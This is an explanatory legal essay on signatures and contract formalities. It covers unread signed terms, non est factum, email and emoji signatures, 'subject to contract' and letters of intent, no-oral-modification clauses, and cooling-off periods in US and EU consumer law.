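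The law normally implies a promise that goods are fit for their purpose. But in ICLR's *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), a clause in small print excluded "any express or implied condition, statement, or warranty, statutory or otherwise". L'Estrange had signed the contract without reading the clause, and she lost the case. The case summary *L’Estrange v F Graucob Limited* gives Lord Justice Scrutton's rule that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a contractual document binds whoever signs it, and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

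Clarke and Kapnoullas note that the future Lord Denning, the barrister who won the case for the sellers, later joined the rule's critics. Since 1977 a British statute has let courts strike out many unreasonable exclusion clauses, but Scrutton's rule still determines whether the clause was part of the contract.

### Why an unread signature binds

The rule exists mainly because other people have to be able to rely on a signature. *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004), a High Court of Australia decision, explains that a reasonable person infers from a signature that the signer either has read the document and approves of it or is willing to take the chance of being bound by whatever it contains. The other party usually can't tell which is true and doesn't need to know.

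People who were not present at the signing rely on signatures too. A finance company that buys a thousand equipment leases from a dealer cannot call every customer to ask whether they read the lease.

The Australian judges also quoted the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought that signatures would lose much of their value if courts did not normally treat them as conclusive. Like the philosopher H. L. A. Hart before him, Atiyah asked whether a signature is evidence of agreement or is itself what counts as agreement. Suppose a customer films herself signing a contract with her eyes shut. If her signature were only evidence that she agreed to the terms, the film would largely rebut it. Under *L'Estrange* the film makes no difference, so the rule is much closer to treating the signature itself as agreement.

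The same reasoning applies when someone signs on another person's behalf. In an 1878 case that the High Court of Australia later cited, a man sent cattle by rail in the charge of a drover who could not read. The drover signed a contract that limited the railway's liability, and the court held his employer to it, as if the employer had signed without reading.

The rule covers only documents that a reasonable person would take to be contractual. If a builder's foreman signs a crane driver's time sheet that mentions a trade association's standard terms, his signature confirms the driver's hours but does not change the crane hire contract.

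### When the other side misdescribes the document

Misrepresentation is the easier way to escape a signed term. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant asked a woman to sign a paper when she brought in a wedding dress for cleaning. She asked why. According to the passage reprinted by Trans-Lex, the assistant said the cleaners would not accept liability for certain specified risks, including damage to beads and sequins. But the paper excluded liability for any damage, however caused. The dress came back stained, and the cleaners could not rely on the clause.

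The trial judge called the assistant's misrepresentation "a perfectly innocent one". The assistant did not need to intend to deceive, because the test is whether she gave the customer a false impression of the document's effect and so led her to sign. The customer could rely on the assistant's explanation without checking it against the small print. If the assistant had asked her to sign without explaining the document, the customer would have been in the same position as L'Estrange.

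However, misrepresentation makes a contract *voidable*, which means it stands until the victim cancels it. If a swindler gets a house this way and mortgages it before the victim finds out, a lender unaware of the fraud can normally keep its mortgage. To defeat that lender, the victim has to show that the document was void from the start. The plea for this is *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". It began in the sixteenth century as a defence for people who could not read and had signed a deed that someone had misread to them.

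### Mrs Gallie's house

The leading case on the plea is *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970). Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, had a long lease on her house. According to vLex's *Gallie v Lee*, she gave the title deeds to a nephew she trusted, intending to give him the house immediately. She knew he wanted to raise money on it and that his business associate, Lee, would help. The student case note *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)* adds that she expected to keep living there rent-free.

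In June 1962 Lee wanted her to sign a document. Her glasses were broken, so she had to ask him what it was. He told her that it was a deed giving the house to her nephew, and she signed. It was really a sale of the house to Lee. According to the law review comment *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, she didn't notice whose name was on it because her glasses were broken. Lee mortgaged the house to a building society for £2,000. When he stopped making the payments, the society claimed possession.

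Lee had lied to her, but the building society had not, so she needed to plead *non est factum*. She won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal. After she died, her executrix, Saunders, lost in the House of Lords.

The Lords asked whether the document differed enough from the one Mrs Gallie thought she was signing. Lawyers often say that the difference must be radical, and the case summary *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* describes it as "essentially different in substance or in kind". Mrs Gallie had meant to transfer her house so that her nephew could borrow against it. The deed instead transferred it so that another man, who was working with her nephew, could do so. Naming the wrong man was a serious mistake, but the Lords did not think it turned the deed into a different kind of transaction.

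The plea is also open only to signers who were blind, illiterate, or otherwise unable, through no fault of their own, to understand the document without an explanation. They must also show that they took reasonable care. Mrs Gallie could have waited until her spectacles were mended or asked someone other than Lee to read the deed to her.

Her carelessness counted against her because the plea would have shifted the loss to the building society, which Lee had also deceived. The society had lent money on a deed that looked in order and carried her real signature, and she was the one who could have prevented the fraud by checking. An earlier case had held that carelessness defeated the plea only for documents such as cheques and bills of exchange. The Lords overruled that case, so a careless signer now bears the loss whatever kind of document she signed.

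This was harsh on her. A building society can absorb a bad loan of £2,000 far more easily than a widow can cope with losing her home, and it can ask who lives in the house before it lends. The procedure for protecting guarantors would not have helped her either, because Lee borrowed as the apparent owner and she did not guarantee his loan.

The plea occasionally succeeds. In a later property case reported by Estates Gazette, a man who could not understand English signed a transfer, relying on the people present to tell him what it was. The trial judge believed him and found that he had acted carefully in his circumstances, and the appeal failed.

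### When the other side knows that nobody has read it

Mrs Gallie's building society had no reason to doubt her signature, but a car rental clerk who has just watched a customer sign a form in a few seconds has good reason to doubt that the customer read the back of it.

In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), a regular customer paid extra for a "collision damage waiver", which he understood to be full insurance for the car. He signed the contract without reading it, drank some alcohol, and drove into a pole. A clause on the back, in type so faint that his copy was barely legible, removed the cover if he had been drinking. LawNow's *Whatever Happened to Tilden Rent a Car* reports that two of the three judges in Ontario's Court of Appeal ruled for him.

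Mr Justice Dubin's test appears in the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *MacQuarie Equipment Finance Ltd. v. 2326695 Ontario Ltd. (Durham Drug Store)* (2020). If a company knows or ought to know that a signature does not represent the signer's true intention, and that the signer is unaware of harsh terms in the form, it cannot enforce those terms unless it took reasonable steps to point them out. The customer doesn't have to prove fraud, misrepresentation or *non est factum*. *Absurd Contracts* notes that the judges adopted Canadian scholar Stephen Waddams's view that the law should protect reliance on a signature only where that reliance is reasonable.

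The Ontario court applied the test again in the 2020 case. Zeinab Abdulaziz ran a pharmacy and had agreed to host a telemedicine studio for a company called Medview. She expected someone to bring Medview's service agreement, which let her end the arrangement early if Medview defaulted. Instead, a broker arrived while she was serving customers and gave her an equipment lease from a different company, printed in tiny type on two dense pages. She signed within minutes. The lease committed her to pay $98,522 and did not allow her to cancel for any reason. Medview's service turned out to lack regulatory approval, which made the equipment useless to her.

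The judges accepted that clauses against cancellation are common and usually fair. This one was harsh because it contradicted the agreement she expected, and the broker knew what she expected. She could return the equipment and stop paying.

*Toll* reached the opposite result in 2004, on less sympathetic facts. The carrier, Finemores, let a consignment of flu vaccine get too cold. The importer's representative, Mr Gardiner-Garden, had signed an "Application for Credit" with fifteen conditions on the back, one of which excluded all liability for damage. He had not read them, although a line just above his signature asked him to. Two lower courts held that Finemores had not done enough to draw his attention to such drastic terms, and the vaccine's distributor, Alphapharm, recovered $683,061.86.

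The High Court made Alphapharm pay the money back. The judges said it was hard to imagine what more notice Finemores could have given. But they also rejected the idea that a company must give notice of terms that someone has signed. That requirement came from cases about railway and cloakroom tickets, which nobody signs. The judges asked where applying it to signed documents would leave a third party who later came to hold one. They also doubted that judges could reliably tell which terms are unusual enough to need special notice. Alphapharm had not signed anything itself, but it had left the importer to make the arrangements with Finemores, so the importer's signature bound it.

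The two courts disagree about the rule, but each might well have decided the other's case the same way. An Ontario judge could have found that a printed request to read the conditions was reasonable notice to a business whose goods were insured. Alphapharm's manager later read the same terms and had no objection. An Australian judge could have found for Clendenning on the ground of misrepresentation, if the clerk had led him to think the cover was complete, or under consumer legislation, which the High Court cited as a reason to leave the general rule unchanged.

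Ontario's approach seems better where the company that wants to enforce the term also watched the customer sign. If the company knew he hadn't read the form, there is little reason to protect its reliance on his signature. The High Court's worry about third parties is stronger when the contract has passed to someone who wasn't at the signing.

### Email footers and a thumbs-up

Courts have never required a signature to be a handwritten name, and have accepted crosses, initials, rubber stamps and, for a will in 1935, a thumbprint. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English judge accepted an email footer. Solicitors for two neighbours had settled a right-of-way dispute by email, with one side agreeing to sell the other some land. The 1989 Act requires a signed document for a contract to sell land. The seller's solicitor had ended his email with "Many thanks", and his software added his name and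 contact details underneath.

The seller argued that nobody had signed anything. The judge held that the email footer was a signature because somebody had set it up on purpose, the solicitor knew it would appear, and his "Many thanks" suggested that he was relying on it to sign off. The recipient also could not tell whether the solicitor had typed his name or the software had inserted it.

Chris Achter, a Canadian farmer, sent what *I Do Solemnly* (Ilg, 2025) calls "the most famous emoji in the history of Western Canadian grain contracts". He had sold grain to South West Terminal for years. During the pandemic its buyer, Kent Mickleborough, began texting him photographs of contracts and asking him to confirm. In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), the King's Bench for Saskatchewan noted that before the emoji Achter had replied "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup" to three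 contracts, and had delivered the grain each time.

In March 2021 Mickleborough texted Achter a contract for 87 tonnes of flax at $669.26 a tonne, with the message "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. His crop failed, and by the end of November flax cost $1,614.09 a tonne. Achter said the emoji meant only that he had received the contract. The trial judge rejected this because of the earlier texts and awarded the buyer the difference in price, $82,200.21.

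In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), all three judges of the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan agreed that there was a contract and that the texts were a sufficient written record of it. They disagreed about the signature, which Saskatchewan's version of the Statute of Frauds requires for any sale of goods worth $50 or more. The majority reasoned that a signature identifies the signer and shows that he approves of the document. The emoji showed approval, and the data attached to the text, including Achter's phone number, identified him. If the law also required some solemnity, he met that requirement by sending the emoji expecting it to bind him.

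Mr Justice Barrington-Foote dissented. In his view, the statute requires more than a "yes" from a known phone number, and treating every such "yes" as a signature makes the requirement meaningless. He thought only the legislature should make that change. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in July 2025 (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025).

The majority probably reached the fairer result, since Achter had agreed to the deal and wanted to escape it after the price rose. But the dissent better explains what a signature requirement is for. If any recorded agreement from an identifiable person counts as a signature, the signature adds nothing to the written record and no longer marks a separate moment of commitment. Abolishing the requirement would be a more straightforward way to get this result. The majority pointed out that several provinces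 have done so and that Saskatchewan's law reform body has proposed it.

The European Union deals with the variety of electronic signatures by grading them. Its eIDAS Regulation of 2014 sets out three levels:

- A *simple* electronic signature is any electronic data that someone attaches to or associates with a document in order to sign it, such as a typed name.
- An *advanced* signature must also be uniquely linked to the signer, identify her, be under her sole control, and reveal any later change to the document.
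- A *qualified* signature is an advanced one that she makes with a certified device and backs with a certificate from an approved provider.

A court may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic, but only a qualified electronic signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Higher levels of electronic signature give better proof of who signed and what they signed, but not that the signer read it. Germany does not accept even a qualified signature on a guarantee given by an ordinary person, presumably because signing by hand is meant to make the person stop and think.

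### Identity, assent, knowledge and deliberation

People take a signature to show who signed, and that the signer agreed, knew the terms, and thought about it before signing.

If a defendant denies that the signature is his, the claimant has to prove that it is. The strength of the proof depends on the method of signing. A text message identifies the phone it was sent from, but someone else could have used that phone, though Achter never claimed that anyone had.

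The law infers assent from a signature, except on the grounds that Curtis established and Mrs Gallie failed to establish. The inference is usually sound for the deal itself. L'Estrange wanted a cigarette machine, and Clendenning wanted to rent a car.

A signature does not prove that the signer knew the terms. Courts hold that it doesn't matter whether the signer read the document. They do not really presume that the signer read it, and such a presumption would be harder to defend because it would often be false. The survey of guarantors in New South Wales showed that people can miss an important clause even when their homes are at stake, and there is even less reason to expect careful reading from someone who clicks through a website's terms.

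The best-known experimental evidence that signing makes people deliberate is unreliable. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. One of their experiments used data from a car insurer whose customers had to report their mileage. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six attempts to reproduce the effect, including a direct replication, with 1,235 people, of one of the laboratory experiments. They found no effect. The following year the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

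That failure concerns where on the page people sign, and leaves open whether signing works better than not signing, or ink better than a click. *What's in a name?* (Chou, 2015) found that people who signed electronically cheated more than people who signed by hand. Chou suggested that an electronic signature gives signers a weaker sense of being personally involved. Her companion paper, *Paperless and Soulless*, found that readers also responded less favourably to documents signed electronically. These results are plausible, but they come from a field whose most famous finding collapsed, and being honest in an experiment is different from taking care over a contract.

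Leszczyńska's unpublished experiment is more relevant, as it found that people were more cautious when signing in ink than when clicking. If she and Chou are right, the methods that courts now accept most readily are the ones that do least to make people pause. In *Neocleous*, a solicitor bound his client to a land sale with a footer that his software added to every email, even though the statute was meant to stop people from committing themselves inadvertently.

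## "Subject to contract" and letters of intent

Lawyers who negotiate by email can avoid binding a client by accident if they head their messages "subject to contract". The words mean that nothing in the correspondence commits anyone until the parties make a formal contract. No statute requires this formality. The parties choose it themselves, often for a deal they could legally make over the telephone. It is the clearest example of Fuller's channeling function, because the words only show that the parties are still negotiating. They don't prove what the terms are, and they probably don't make anyone more careful.

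### What the words do

In *Winn v Bull* (1877), a man had agreed in writing to take a lease of a house, "subject to the preparation and approval of a formal contract". The document contained the other terms, and the other party asked the court to enforce the agreement. Sir George Jessel refused, saying that when people make their agreement subject to a formal contract, "it means what it says". If they mention a formal contract without making the deal depend on it, a judge must decide whether they only wanted their terms written up properly or meant to make a new agreement later.

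Lord Justice Lewison defined "subject to contract" more fully in the Court of Appeal's *Joanne Properties Ltd v Moneything Capital & Anr* (2020). The phrase means that neither party intends to be bound "either in law or in equity" until they make a formal contract, and that each can withdraw until then. The mention of equity matters because proprietary estoppel, which helped Yaxley get his lease in Cromer, is an equitable doctrine. An owner who has said in writing that she may still withdraw gives a builder much less reason to expect a right in her property.

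The phrase became common in land sales. Lord Denning said in 1975 that solicitors routinely began their letters with it so that nothing said in conversation would bind the client. An English land contract now needs a signed document, so the phrase probably matters more in deals that need no particular form. Judges have applied it to the settlement of a shipbuilding dispute, the supply of machinery and the sale of copyright in a music track.

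The phrase "subject to contract" can also hurt the person who introduces it. In December 1951 Violet Cameron signed a document agreeing to sell her farm in Western Australia to Norman Masters and his wife for £17,500. She had inherited the farm and wanted to consult her solicitor, so she made the agreement subject to a formal contract acceptable to her solicitors. Her agent told her that the farm was sold, and Masters paid the agent £1,750, which the receipt called a deposit.

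Masters then moved some belongings into the house and altered it, put up a tank, and spread seed and fertiliser. He insisted on taking possession by the agreed date in March, so Mrs Cameron sold her sheep and bought a house in Perth. Then he ran into financial difficulties and refused to go on with the purchase.

The trial judge thought the document was a binding contract, but Masters won the appeal and was entitled to his deposit back, less some legal costs. The High Court of Australia's *Masters v. Cameron* (1954) distinguishes three things that people may intend when they agree on terms and also plan to sign a formal contract:

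- They may mean to be bound immediately, and want the document only to restate their terms more fully or precisely.
- They may have agreed every term and be bound, but with some obligation that does not fall due until they sign. In an earlier case the buyer had to pay "on the signing of the contract", and the court could order the parties to sign.
- They may not mean to make any bargain until they sign.

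Mrs Cameron and Masters had not yet made a bargain, because her solicitors could still add whatever they fairly thought appropriate. His work on the farm showed that he confidently expected the sale to go through, but it did not change this, and she knew what the document said. The judges called the result most unfortunate for her and pointed out that she had put the sentence in herself. She wanted it for her own protection, but it left Masters equally free to withdraw. A clause that let only her withdraw would have served her better, though he might not have signed it.

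### How people lose the protection

Joanne Properties owned a building in Wandsworth and had fallen behind on a loan from Moneything. It claimed that Moneything had obtained the loan agreement by undue influence. The two companies signed a formal agreement to sell the building and set aside £140,000 of the proceeds. Their solicitors then negotiated how to divide that sum.

On 11 July 2019 Joanne's solicitor offered £72,000 by telephone. Moneything's solicitor noted that it was a firm offer that would conclude the matter if accepted, and replied by email that his client would take £75,000. Joanne's solicitor replied the same day with an email that began "Agreed." Both emails had "subject to contract" in the heading. Later that month Moneything's solicitor sent a draft court order to record the settlement, which included several terms nobody had discussed. Joanne, which had changed solicitors,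 eventually said there was no settlement.

The first judge disagreed because the money was the only real issue, the amount was settled, and even the man who controlled Joanne had believed the dispute was over. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because he had confused whether the parties had settled enough terms to make a workable contract with whether they intended to be bound yet. The word "agreed" helped to show that the terms were settled, but the "subject to contract" heading showed that the parties did not yet intend to be bound.

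Once people start negotiating subject to contract, the condition normally applies to everything they write until they sign. They can drop it only by agreeing to do so, either expressly or by necessary implication. Lord Justice Templeman explained in an earlier case why judges insist on this. People in negotiations are optimistic and often talk as though they already have a deal. If judges gave weight to such remarks, nobody could tell from the documents whether there was a contract.

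Email programs usually repeat the subject line in a reply, so Joanne's solicitor may not have typed the words or even noticed them. The court still held him to them, because an experienced solicitor must be taken to know what they mean. The heading, like the email footer in *Neocleous*, had legal effect whether or not the sender thought about it.

The words "subject to contract" do not always prevent an agreement from binding the parties. Estates Gazette reports a case in which the phrase referred to a document that the owners' solicitors had to submit, the developers' solicitors had to approve with any reasonable amendments, and both parties had to exchange. Mr Justice Nourse found this context exceptional enough to treat the parties as already bound. Parties can also abandon the condition through their conduct, as a dairy company and its supplier did without realising it.

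### Starting work on a letter of intent

A letter of intent records that people mean to make a contract, often so that one of them can start work before the contract is finished. In February 2005 the dairy company Müller wanted RTS to build automated lines for its factory in Market Drayton, with the factory in full production by the end of September. Müller sent RTS a letter of intent setting the price at £1,682,000 and told it to start immediately. The letter allowed four weeks to settle the full terms, which would follow a standard form known as MF/1. Until then only Müller could cancel, and if it did, it would pay RTS's expenses but no profit.

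Although it was called a letter of intent, both sides accepted that this letter, with RTS's reply, was a contract. This temporary contract was extended several times and ended on 27 May, when the parties had nearly finished the full contract. Under clause 48 of the draft, the full contract would not take effect until each party had signed a copy and exchanged it with the other, which meant the same as "subject to contract". The parties settled the last important point on 5 July but never signed the full contract.

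RTS kept working, and Müller paid instalments of the price. On 25 August they agreed that RTS would deliver one line before the other. By November they were in dispute, and RTS later sued, claiming money due under a contract. The trial judge found a contract to do the agreed work for the agreed price, but without the MF/1 terms. The Court of Appeal found no contract, because the parties had not complied with clause 48. The UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010) holds that there was a contract on the full negotiated terms, including MF/1, and that the parties had waived clause 48 by 25 August.

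This mattered because the detailed terms limited what RTS would have to pay if the equipment failed. Müller feared that its damages for failed performance tests might be only 2.5% of the price. Müller had proposed the MF/1 terms but now argued that they did not apply. RTS had based its claim on a contract but argued on appeal that no contract existed.

The Supreme Court thought neither position made commercial sense. The parties had agreed essentially everything, done substantial work, and varied their agreement in August without anyone suggesting that there was no contract to vary. The judges said that courts should not lightly find that people have waived a "subject to contract" condition, and that their conduct must be unequivocal, though it need not include an express statement.

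Starting work does not by itself create a contract. In *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge* (1984), a supplier also started before the formal contract was ready, but the parties were still arguing about whose standard terms would apply. One set put no limit on the supplier's liability for delay, and the other excluded it. The judge found no contract, since it would be extraordinary if a supplier, by doing as the buyer asked, took on an unlimited liability that it would never have accepted in writing. Masters's improvements to the farm also differ from RTS's work, because he was preparing for a sale whose final terms the solicitors had yet to write, while RTS and Müller were carrying out the deal itself.

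The Supreme Court's moral was to agree first and start work later. Businesses evidently do not follow this advice, since the trial judge in the High Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Ltd v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2008) had called the case "another example" of the perils of working under a letter of intent. The obvious reason is delay. Müller had about seven months to get its factory running, and weeks spent on contract schedules would have held up the robots and conveyors. A safer compromise is to extend the temporary contract each time it is about to expire, as Müller and RTS did until May.

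### Promises to keep negotiating

American courts recognise a type of commitment that falls between a full contract and no contract. The leading case is *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (1987), which Judge Leval decided in the federal district court in New York. Teachers, an institutional lender, and Tribune had exchanged letters about a 14-year loan of $76 million at 15.25% interest. The letters called the deal a "binding agreement", but the parties still had to prepare final documents.

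According to LexPlug's *Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association of America v. Tribune Co*, Tribune was selling the Daily News Building and hoped to use the loan to get cash immediately while deferring tax and keeping the debt off its balance sheet. The lender had no such interest in Tribune's accounts, so the parties could disagree over the remaining terms.

Following the case, lawyers divide binding preliminary agreements into two types. In the first, the parties have agreed on everything that matters and only the paperwork remains, so either can enforce the deal even if nobody signs the final document. In the second, they have agreed on the main terms but left others open. They must negotiate the open terms in good faith, but they don't have to reach agreement. If good-faith negotiations fail, neither has to go through with the deal.

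The duty to negotiate still has some effect. A borrower that has committed itself to 15.25% for fourteen years will have second thoughts if interest rates fall. It is not allowed to simply walk away, or to insist on a new condition that contradicts the agreed terms. But it can hold out for a reasonable version of a term the letters left open, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether the disagreement is honest or a pretext.

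The first type closely resembles the Australian case of people who are bound immediately and want a fuller document later. The second has no counterpart in the Australian list. English judges have traditionally been less receptive to such commitments, and one remarked in 1912 that the law does not recognise a contract to enter into a contract. The American approach better protects a lender that has set aside $76 million and turned other borrowers away, but it is more complicated than the English one because it adds another category into which a vaguely worded letter might fall.

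### Texaco v Pennzoil

In December 1983 the oil company Pennzoil offered to buy 16 million shares of Getty Oil at $100 each. Within a week, a family trust and a museum that together held about 52% of Getty Oil had signed a memorandum with Pennzoil at $110 a share, subject to approval by Getty Oil's board. The board thought the price too low, but on 3 January 1984 it voted 15 to 1 to accept if Pennzoil added a deferred payment of at least $5 a share. There was evidence that Pennzoil agreed before the meeting ended.

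The next day Getty Oil announced an "agreement in principle". The announcement described what each party would pay and receive, and said the transaction was subject to the signing of a definitive merger agreement. Lawyers began to draft one. Meanwhile Getty Oil's investment banker kept looking for a higher price, and Texaco offered $125. On 5 January the museum and the trust agreed to sell to Texaco, and on the 6th Getty Oil's board accepted Texaco's offer.

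Pennzoil sued Texaco for knowingly inducing the sellers to break a contract. The jury found that the sellers had intended to bind themselves on 3 January, and awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion for its loss and $3 billion in punitive damages. The Court of Appeals of Texas' *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil, Co* (1987) upheld the finding that there was a contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Loses Appeal in Merger Case but Portion of Fine Is Cut* (1987) reports that the judges cut the punitive damages by $2 billion, leaving a total of $8.53 billion. The parties settled in 1988.

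New York law governed the contract, and on this point its rule is close to the English one. If either party makes clear that it will not be bound until it signs a final document, there is no contract before then. To decide whether the parties had done so, the Texas court considered four factors:

1. *Had anyone expressly reserved the right not to be bound before signing?* The judges thought the announcement was unclear. It said that the "transaction", not the agreement, was subject to a signed document, and it described what the parties "will" do.
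2. *Had anyone accepted part performance?* There was very little, but Texaco had stepped in after only about 48 hours.
3. *Had the parties agreed all the essential terms?* Texaco listed several open points, such as who would buy the museum's shares. The jury was entitled to treat them as details.
4. *Was the deal so large or complex that people would normally expect a signed contract?* It was, and this favoured Texaco, but the judges did not think it was decisive.

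The lawyers for Getty Oil and the museum had changed "agreement" to "agreement in principle" in the announcement. Texaco's witnesses said the lawyers did this to show that nothing was binding yet. Pennzoil's witnesses said business people use the phrase when they have made a deal and only the details remain. Both sides may have been sincere, so the phrase is a bad marker of whether a deal is binding.

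The appeal judges held that the jury could reasonably think the sellers were bound, but did not decide that question themselves. *Pennzoil v. Texaco* (1988), an article in the Alberta Law Review, cites evidence that supported Pennzoil. While the museum negotiated secretly with Texaco, its lawyer told his associate to say that they were not ready to discuss the merger document. Getty Oil had also not told Pennzoil that it was unhappy with the deal.

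An English judge would probably have found no contract, because "subject to execution of a definitive merger agreement" is close to the phrase in *Winn v Bull*. That seems the better result. Both systems respect the parties' intentions, but the weakness of the American approach was that a jury had to reconstruct them over many weeks from press releases, meeting notes and the testimony of people with billions of dollars at stake. Texaco was ordered to pay the damages, although the sellers had chosen the unclear words. Such wording has to be clear to outsiders too, because a rival bidder may have little other evidence of whether a company is still for sale.

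Parties can easily write a clearer statement that they are not yet bound. Reed Smith's *Texas Supreme Court reaffirms the principle of freedom of contract* (2020) recommends a clause in which both parties acknowledge that neither has to complete the deal until they sign a definitive agreement containing all its terms. The firm warns that people who sign such a clause often start acting as though the deal were done, and then have to argue about whether it is.

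### Clauses that bar oral changes

Parties can also require a formality for later changes to a contract. A *no-oral-modification clause* lets them change the contract only in writing, usually with signatures. It protects a large company from casual promises by its staff and helps both sides avoid arguments about what someone said on the telephone.

In *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause requiring changes to a contract to be in writing is effective. One objection is that the people who made the rule should be able to unmake it. If a landlord and tenant agree orally to reduce the rent, they have presumably agreed to ignore the clause as well. It is also odd that they cannot orally change a contract they could have made orally. Lord Sumption answered that people are free to choose their terms when they make a contract, and that a promise to use a certain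 form for changes limits their freedom afterwards, as any other promise does.

His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people can normally release each other from a promise if they both agree. Lord Briggs agreed with the result but would have let the parties drop the clause orally, either expressly or by necessary implication. The same test applies to dropping "subject to contract". Lord Briggs's approach would keep most of the clause's benefit, since a tenant who could prove only a conversation about rent would still lose.

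Under the majority's rule, a tenant who has relied on an oral change may still be protected by estoppel. But as in *Actionstrength*, the tenant needs some assurance beyond the informal promise.

### When people don't know the marker

In a 2003 case quoted by the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Mummery said that "everybody", including the litigant in front of him, knew what "subject to contract" meant in a land sale. People who have bought a house in England may know what it means, but a decorator who receives the phrase at the top of an email about a job is less likely to.

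Weil's *A Real Beating or a Written Agreement* observes that many people assume there is no contract without a written agreement. In questionnaire experiments, Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and David Hoffman found that laypeople think of contracts mainly in terms of formalities such as signing, rather than agreement itself.

Weil illustrates the danger of this assumption with a conversation in a London pub in January 2013. Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct, talked of paying a consultant, Jeff Blue, £15 million if he could get the company's share price to £8. The High Court decided in 2017 that this was not a contract because the tone was joking and details were missing, such as how long the price had to stay at £8. Its reasons did not include the lack of a document or the drinking, so Ashley could have owed the money if the conversation had been more serious and detailed.

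This mistake is easier to make in text messages, because they feel like conversation but leave a written record. In two 2025 English decisions, *DAZN v Coupang* and *Jaevee Homes v Fincham*, judges found binding contracts in exchanges that included WhatsApp messages. Someone who assumes that nothing counts until there is a document to sign will see no need to write "subject to contract" in a chat, and so will lack the protection they need there.

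A seller who receives the word "Agreed" under a heading she doesn't understand may make the opposite mistake and turn away other buyers, as Mrs Cameron sold her sheep. If the buyer knows what the heading means, he has a free option at her expense, much like the merchant who kept quiet about a missing signature under the old Statute of Frauds.

The remedy is easier here than for most formalities, because the parties don't have to use the phrase "subject to contract". The High Court of Australia said that no special form of words was essential. If a buyer writes "neither of us is committed until we have both signed", a seller who has never dealt with a solicitor will understand that she shouldn't rely on the sale yet, for example by selling her sheep.

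## Cooling-off and waiting periods

People who negotiate "subject to contract" can withdraw until they sign. Consumer law sometimes lets a buyer withdraw after signing as well. In the United States, a woman who signs a contract for a new roof with a door-to-door salesman on Monday can normally cancel until midnight on Thursday. She doesn't have to give a reason or show that the salesman lied.

A *right of withdrawal* like hers differs from a *waiting period*, which delays the act itself. In a state with a three-day wait, a handgun buyer leaves the shop without the gun and has to go back for it. Doing nothing leaves the woman's roof contract in force but leaves the buyer without the gun.

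Legislators don't always treat the difference between a waiting period and a cooling-off period as important. In 1968 an American congressman proposed that lenders disclose their terms three days before making a loan secured on someone's home. The Truth in Lending Act, as passed, instead gave borrowers three days to cancel after the loan was made. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, notes that the official report gives no reason for the change. The borrower still gets three days to think, but she has already agreed to the loan and must cancel it if she changes her mind.

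Both rules assume that whatever distorts a person's judgement will soon pass. The salesman leaves, or the buyer's anger fades, and she can compare prices or talk to someone she trusts. Neither rule does much for a wife who guarantees her husband's debts out of fear, because her fear will probably outlast the delay.

### Doorstep sales in America

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, issued its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972. Supporters argued that customers can walk away from a salesperson in a shop but not in their own living room. Sovern quotes testimony about a visiting salesperson who told a widow with little education that a set of encyclopedias was a "ticket to college" for her three children.

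The FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* applies when a seller solicits a sale in person and the buyer agrees to it away from the seller's place of business, even if the buyer invited the seller. The minimum price is $25 for sales at the buyer's home and, since the FTC (2015) amended the rule, $130 for sales at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds.

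The seller must tell the buyer aloud about her right to cancel and give her two copies of a cancellation form, so that she can post one and keep the other. If she cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund her. She must make any goods available at her home in substantially the same condition as when she received them, but the seller pays for their return.

The FTC (2019) lists exceptions including real estate, insurance, securities, and goods the buyer needs in an emergency. Repairs the buyer asked for are also exempt, but anything else the repairer sells during the visit is not.

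### Distance sales in Europe

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers fourteen days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by telephone, by post or on the doorstep. The fourteen days start on delivery for goods and when the contract is made for services. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about this right, the buyer can withdraw up to a year later.

The buyer normally pays to return the goods, unless the seller agreed to pay or failed to warn her of the cost. The seller refunds the price and the standard charge for the original delivery. If the buyer used the goods more than was necessary to check them, she must pay for the resulting loss in value. Buyers generally can't return perishable or custom-made goods, or withdraw from a hotel booking for a particular date.

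The starting dates reflect different purposes. Someone who orders shoes online may be under no pressure to buy, but she can't try them on until they arrive, so a period that ended before delivery would be of little use to her. The American period starts at the sale because it is mainly meant to counter pressure from the salesman, so it doesn't help much if he lied about the quality of something that arrives three weeks later.

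Since 19 June 2026, websites and apps that sell to EU consumers have also needed an online withdrawal function. The new Article 11a, which EU Monitor reproduces, creates a procedure with four steps:

1. The seller displays a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period.
2. The buyer gives or confirms her name, which contract she means, and where to send the acknowledgement.
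3. She submits this by pressing a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or similar.
4. The seller sends her an acknowledgement that records what she submitted, with the date and time.

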